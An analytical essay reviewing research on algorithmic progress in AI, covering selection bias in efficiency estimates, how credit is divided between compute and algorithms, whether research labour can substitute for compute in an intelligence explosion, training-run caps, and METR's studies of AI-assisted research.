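*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) describes another problem with estimates based on published models. The equation from Ho and colleagues gives every developer the same efficiency factor at a given date. But some developers have better algorithms than others, and they have a good idea of this from small experiments before they decide how much compute and data to use.

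Developers can differ greatly in how efficiently they use compute. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and that Microsoft used it 60 times as efficiently. They also found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, even after allowing for developer and release period.

Whitfill works through the argument for data alone. Let ε be the amount by which a developer's algorithms are better or worse than the trend for that date. Then the loss L depends on the amount of data D as follows:

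log L = constant − β × (log D + g × year + ε)

Here β measures how much extra data helps, and g is the rate of algorithmic progress researchers want to estimate. They cannot observe ε, so their regression leaves it out. If developers with better algorithms also use more data, the regression attributes some of the algorithms' improvements to the data, making the estimate of β too high and the estimate of g too low. If developers with better algorithms use less data, both errors reverse, and progress looks faster than it was.

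Algorithm quality and dataset size could be correlated positively or negatively. A company with strong engineers may be good at both designing algorithms and gathering data, but a company that is already ahead because of its algorithms has less reason to pay for more data. Whitfill simulated both cases using the real dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues and a true rate of progress of 45 percent a year. The regression estimated 16.5 percent a year when the correlation between ε and log D was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5. The exact estimates depend on how much variation in algorithms Whitfill assumed.

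Some evidence suggests that Ho and colleagues' estimate of the rate of progress is too high. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed put β at about 0.37, but their fit gives about 0.04. Since the rate of progress is the yearly effect divided by β, the true rate could be about nine times lower. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their dataset. Even so, Anson Ho has called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

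A ninefold correction is probably too large. It would mean that the compute needed for a given performance halves only about every six years, whereas Patel and Han's joint gain of 1.57-fold a year implies a halving about every year and a half. Their experiment covers later years and includes better data, but selection cannot distort it in the same way because they set the compute themselves.

### Dividing the credit

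Much of the interest in these estimates is in how to divide credit for AI's progress between algorithms and compute. The division depends on the order in which one adds the improvements. Gundlach and colleagues replaced one part at a time and found separate gains that multiply to 21.7, but the whole change from an LSTM to a modern Transformer gave only 7.9. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would do worse there than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

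Shapley values average over the possible orders of the causes, and two causes have only two orders. The example below is calculated from the fitted LSTM and Transformer curves that Gundlach and colleagues published. The values at 10^18 and 10^22 operations are extrapolations.

| Reducible loss | 10^16 FLOPs | 10^18 FLOPs | 10^22 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 3.36 | 2.47 | 1.33 |
| Transformer | 2.80 | 1.83 | 0.78 |

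Suppose a developer goes from an LSTM with 10^16 operations to a Transformer with 10^18, and the loss falls by 1.54. If the developer adds the compute first, it lowers the loss by 0.89, and switching to the Transformer then lowers it by 0.64. If the developer switches to the Transformer first, the switch lowers the loss by 0.56, and the added compute then lowers it by 0.98. Averaged over the two orders, compute contributes about 0.935, or 61 percent of the total.

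If the developer goes all the way to 10^22 operations, compute lowers the loss by 2.03 in either order, which is 78 percent of the total reduction of 2.59. The Transformer lowers it by the other 0.56, also in either order. Splitting the loss this way can completely hide scale dependence. The Transformer's contribution looks constant, but to make up that 0.56, an LSTM would need about 15 times the compute at 10^16 operations and about 3,200 times at 10^22, because further reductions in loss take so much more compute.

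Dividing effective compute instead also gives different answers, depending on whether it is measured in LSTM or Transformer compute. The whole improvement is worth 9.5 factors of ten in LSTM compute, of which the added compute supplies 6, or 63 percent. It is worth only 6.9 factors of ten in Transformer compute, so the same added compute supplies 88 percent.

Published estimates of how much progress came from algorithms and how much from compute differ partly because they divide different quantities. Ho and colleagues use an equation to predict how much perplexity (the exponential of the loss) falls from an older model to a newer one, then divide that fall between algorithms and compute. They attribute 60 to 95 percent of it to compute, by which they mean more parameters and more data. Their main equation has no term for architecture, so it cannot isolate the Transformer's contribution. For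 the change from a 2016 LSTM to a 2018 Transformer, it attributes 21 percent of the fall to algorithms only because two years passed.

Erdil and Besiroglu compare pairs of image classifiers and split the improvement in accuracy among algorithms, compute and data. Algorithms account for 71 percent of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, a classifier from a few years later, but only 25 percent of the improvement from ResNeXt-101 to the much larger BiT-L. Compute accounts for roughly 30 to 50 percent across all their pairs.

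Mertens and colleagues use Shapley values to explain why some models score higher than others, not why scores have risen. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32 percent of the variation in scores, and differences between individual models that the equation does not capture explain 47 percent. Among models from major developers, compute explains 45 percent.

Their better-known figure, that compute accounts for 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier, comes from adding up the terms of the fitted equation, not from Shapley values. They did this for the best model in the first period, Llama 2 70B, and the best in the last, GPT-4.5. Compute's share was 77 percent for Llama 2 70B and 88 percent for GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5's extra compute added 2.9 to the log-odds, more than the total improvement of 2.5 between the two models, because GPT-4.5 used its compute relatively inefficiently. The compute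 figure for GPT-4.5 is an uncertain outside estimate.

A forecaster cannot use any of these shares to predict what would happen if one input stopped growing. In the worked example, compute is credited with 78 percent of the fall in loss, and an LSTM with 10^22 operations would achieve that much. But achieving the other 22 percent without the Transformer would take about 3,200 times that amount of compute. Shares of variation are even less suitable. If every developer used the same amount of compute, compute would explain none of the differences between their models, although nobody could train a model without it. All the splits also take the algorithms as given. Researchers discovered those algorithms while compute was growing, and a split cannot show which ones they would have found without that growth.

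## Whether more research can replace compute

A forecaster using the formula for effective compute can raise the efficiency factor while compute stays flat. A developer may not be able to do the same, because finding new algorithms takes both researchers, who supply ideas and code, and chips to run the tests. Algorithms can keep improving after compute stops growing if good researchers can manage with fewer tests, but not if every idea needs a large test.

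### Labour and experiment compute

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, modelled research output F as a combination of labour L and experiment compute X:

F = (γ × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes X^γ × L^(1−γ).

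Suppose the two inputs have equal weights and a developer increases its research labour without buying any more compute:

| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 (no change) | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | none |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | none |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 5.5 times | none |

The last column matters because AI systems may soon supply most of the labour. In a software-only intelligence explosion, AI systems do AI research, the better algorithms they find let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, and progress keeps accelerating with no added compute. Whitfill and Wu put research output into a growth equation like the one for experiment compute:

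dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × F^λ

As before, β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires λ to be greater than β, so that growth in the workforce more than offsets the increasing difficulty. If σ is below 1, research output has a ceiling, and an explosion requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers would also cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

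### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from what companies bought. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company will buy more compute per researcher, and it will buy much more if the two are easy to exchange:

log(X/L) = constant + σ × log(wage / price of compute)

The data were 27 observations, each for one company in one year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The estimated elasticity of substitution (σ) was 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

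They then changed the second input to the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning tests about as large as the final training run. They calculated this number by dividing experiment compute by the training compute of the final run. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make labour and experiments perfect complements.

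The two versions disagree because they measure the price of compute differently. The first uses the price of a single operation, which fell far relative to a researcher's wage while companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. This suggests that companies substituted compute for researchers. The second uses the price of one frontier-sized test, which rose faster than wages because final training runs grew so quickly. On this view, companies shifted their spending towards compute as it became more expensive, as buyers do when they cannot manage without something.

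Better algorithms do not help in the second version. If a new algorithm makes every training run three times as efficient, the tests and the final run gain equally, so a company can run the same number of frontier-sized tests as before.

This cancellation assumes that the multiplier is the same at every scale. Suppose a company runs its tests with a thousandth of the compute of its final run. On the fitted curves for LSTMs and Transformers, switching to the Transformer gives the final run a multiplier about 15 times as large as the one it gives the tests. In effective compute, the tests are then 1/15,000 the size of the final run. Whitfill and Wu mention that algorithms suited to GPT-2 might be bad for GPT-4, but they leave this out of their equations.

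A more serious weakness in the data is that Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experiment compute. They took the 1:3 ratio of research to training compute that a press report gave for OpenAI in 2024 and applied it to every company in every year. Denain and Wu (2026) arrive at a very different ratio in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with 9.6 percent going to the final runs of released models. Experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research took more than nine times as much as those final runs.

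An error in the ratio would not affect the estimate of σ if the ratio were wrong by the same factor everywhere, but Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio changed over time. Fixing it at 1:3 means that every company always had enough compute for exactly a third of a frontier-sized test. The second estimate is therefore meant to measure how companies trade experiments against labour, but it uses data in which the number of experiments never varies. Denain and Wu's figures for two Chinese companies, 12.3 percent for Z.ai and 22.6 percent for MiniMax, suggest that the ratio may also differ between companies, although the error bars are wide.

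The first estimate also depends heavily on the data and method used. Using only the years from 2020 lowers it to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, and a different way of calculating compute prices lowers it to 0.89, which would make labour and compute complements rather than substitutes. The second estimate stays close to or below zero in every such check, but all the checks keep the fixed ratio. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the results "inconclusive". They suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

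### What small tests can show

A company doesn't have to test every idea at full size. Whitfill and Wu allow for this with an extrapolation factor. If tests at a thousandth of the frontier scale predict the result of a full run, the company can run a thousand times as many with the same compute. But a fixed factor changes neither the estimate of σ nor the conditions for an explosion. More research labour can make up for limited compute only if researchers, human or AI, keep getting better at extrapolating, so that they learn as much from ever smaller tests.

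Research cannot easily replace compute when gains grow with scale, because small experiments can miss them. A single small test would have missed the Chinchilla correction, for instance, which only helps in large runs. In the Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho says that training models to reason would probably have been wasted on GPT-2. The opposite mistake is also common. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

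Forethought argues that larger runs also make good ideas easier to recognise. A new method usually has to beat an old one that people have spent years tuning, and a poor first implementation can hide a small advantage. If nobody had invented the Transformer until 2026, a very bad version would have beaten an LSTM by perhaps 100-fold at today's scale instead of 1,000-fold, but nobody could have overlooked it. On this account, compute can replace some of researchers' judgement, whereas an explosion requires research to replace compute.

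Small tests are more informative when researchers run them at several sizes and compare the slopes. Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's steeper curve this way, though their estimate of the gain at 10^22 operations is very uncertain. This method may be good enough for choosing which ideas deserve a larger test, but researchers still have to run the larger test.

### If training compute stopped growing

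Even a company with unlimited talent for finding algorithms needs training runs large enough to use them. Cunningham and colleagues' extreme alternative to the usual formula, P = min(A, C) × C, describes a world where this limit is absolute. The table compares the two formulas for capability, in arbitrary units:

| Algorithms (A) | Training compute (C) | A × C | min(A, C) × C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
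| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The formulas agree until algorithmic gains exceed compute gains. Under the second formula, the further tenfold improvement in algorithms in the third row does not raise capability. The tenfold increase in compute in the fourth row then raises capability a hundredfold, because it also allows the earlier algorithmic improvement to take effect.

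The second formula also produces the kind of apparent progress that Byrnes describes. If algorithms stay at 1,000 while compute grows from 10 to 100, capability rises from 100 to 10,000. Capability per unit of compute therefore rises from 10 to 100, which looks like a tenfold gain in efficiency. A forecaster who assumed that this gain would continue without more compute would be wrong, because the added compute produced all of it.

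Nobody thinks the real limit is so abrupt. On Forethought's figures for 2017 to 2025, efficiency would still have doubled about every 13 months, instead of every 7, if compute had stayed fixed at 10^18 operations. But almost all of that remaining progress comes from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, without which the doubling time would be far longer.

Cunningham and colleagues respond to their own example by suggesting that growing compute may have led researchers to algorithms that favour large runs, an effect economists call directed technical change. While compute was growing several-fold a year, a method that only helped small models had little commercial value, and without enormous runs, nobody could have tested the methods that need them. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have reason to look for algorithms that get more out of the compute they had, as academic groups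 with small budgets already do.

The reply is plausible, and the steady gains on small models in the NanoGPT speedrun give it some support. But it implies that past rates of progress are a poor guide to progress with fixed compute, because researchers were not mainly looking for gains at a fixed size. How large those gains could be is an open question.

### A software-only intelligence explosion

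In most models of an intelligence explosion, the outcome depends on the returns to research, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, progress accelerates when the returns are above 1, because each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last, and slows when they are below 1.

Ho's essay gives reasons both to raise and to lower estimates of the returns to research. Published estimates lie on either side of 1 and assume that efficiency grows threefold a year. Ho thinks tenfold is closer, which is about twice as fast on a logarithmic scale and would roughly double the estimated returns for the same growth in research effort. But the models also count gains from larger training runs as gains from research, which makes the estimates too high.

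Researchers could get around the limit by finding algorithms that help a great deal at existing sizes. Ho suspects this is hard, because otherwise they would probably have found them already. Improving data might be easier, for example if AI systems could build better practice tasks for reinforcement learning. He now thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before, but does not think the bottlenecks rule one out. He estimates about a 15 percent chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a single year.

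Forethought also sees an argument for raising the odds. If each level of compute makes its own set of algorithms possible, the modest number available at past levels is weak evidence of how many the next level will allow. There might be far more algorithms to discover in an explosion that began when training runs had reached 10^32 operations than in one that began at 10^27. This is a reason for greater uncertainty about large future runs, but it doesn't help a developer whose compute is fixed today.

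Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research output by at least 15 percent. Anthropic's engineers have reported that AI makes them four times as productive. That is very likely an overestimate, but even so it comes to 9 percent per point over the 16 points gained since early 2025, which is below the threshold.

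The 15 percent threshold assumes that efficiency triples every year and that an efficiency gain is worth the same as an equal gain in training compute. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that scale dependence would undermine the second assumption, but it also matters for the first. Replacing the tripling with the 1.5-fold yearly growth that they attribute to small-scale experiments raises the threshold to about 42 percent, with everything else unchanged.

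The model in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) is also sensitive to the rate of efficiency progress. With compute and human labour fixed, an explosion occurred in 49 percent of simulations. The share was zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85 percent in the fifth with the fastest. If part of the measured progress came from growing training runs, the slower simulations are the relevant ones. The compute in this model only runs AI researchers. Tadepalli states that the model does not cover shortages of compute for experiments or training, so 49 percent is the chance of an explosion if neither shortage slows progress.

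### Caps on training runs

Some proposals for slowing AI development would limit the size of training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Forethought discusses, would cap them at 10^24 operations. The proposal would also restrict research on algorithms, because it cites a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability. After five years at that rate, a run at the limit would be as effective as one 243 times larger today. At the 1.6-fold yearly rate estimated from the NanoGPT speedrun, the factor would be about 10. If most gains depend on scale, a cap on training runs would remain effective for longer than its designers expect, and the case for restricting research would be weaker.

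The same reasoning counts against plans that hold algorithms back while compute grows. The *AI 2040* proposal, for example, would slow algorithmic progress while letting training runs grow from 10^26 operations to 10^32 by 2035. Forethought doubts this would work, because larger runs would make existing algorithms more effective and new ones easier to spot.

A cap on the compute used in each training run would give every developer a reason to look for algorithms that work well just below the limit, and this redirected research weakens the argument for caps. Unless the cap also limited total compute, it would not restrict experiments, and a company could use all its compute on thousands of permitted runs.

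### Agents on NanoGPT and progress at Anthropic

Two recent investigations by METR show what AI already contributes to research. Cunningham and colleagues report that in July 2026, METR set AI agents to work on the NanoGPT speedrun. Each agent could use 32 graphics processors and spend up to $10,000 on its own running costs and experiments. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their returns flattened at a few thousand dollars. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, cut the training time by about 1 and 1.5 percent respectively. METR estimated very roughly that human labour costs $2,500 for each 1 percent reduction.

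The experiment fixed the size of the training task but not the amount of experiment compute, which accounted for 70 to 90 percent of spending in most runs. A shortage of chips is therefore unlikely to explain the flattening. The agents mostly adjusted settings and seldom tried anything ambitious. Human contestants did not find compute scarce either. Two of the most successful had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on it in total, and one said that the bottleneck was "ideas, not compute". This is unsurprising in a contest where a full training run takes under two minutes and every test can be run at full scale. The results are weak evidence about companies whose final training runs take months, and developers have since released stronger models.

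According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining internal records and interviewing about 15 employees at Anthropic, a frontier AI company, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check its reasoning.

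Anthropic's compute was not fixed during this period. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but that leaves open how fast progress would have been if training compute had not grown at all. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses METR's finding that no bottleneck was in sight, but a company that keeps adding chips would not be expected to run short of them.

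Experiment compute may have grown too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for testing. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, which has an elasticity of substitution of 1. Doubling the rate of progress would then take 3.5 times the labour if compute stayed fixed, but only twice the labour if compute also doubled. Allowing for compute growth reduces the share of Anthropic's acceleration due to AI from 80 percent to less than half. The result depends on how closely Anthropic's experiment compute followed its researchers' productivity.
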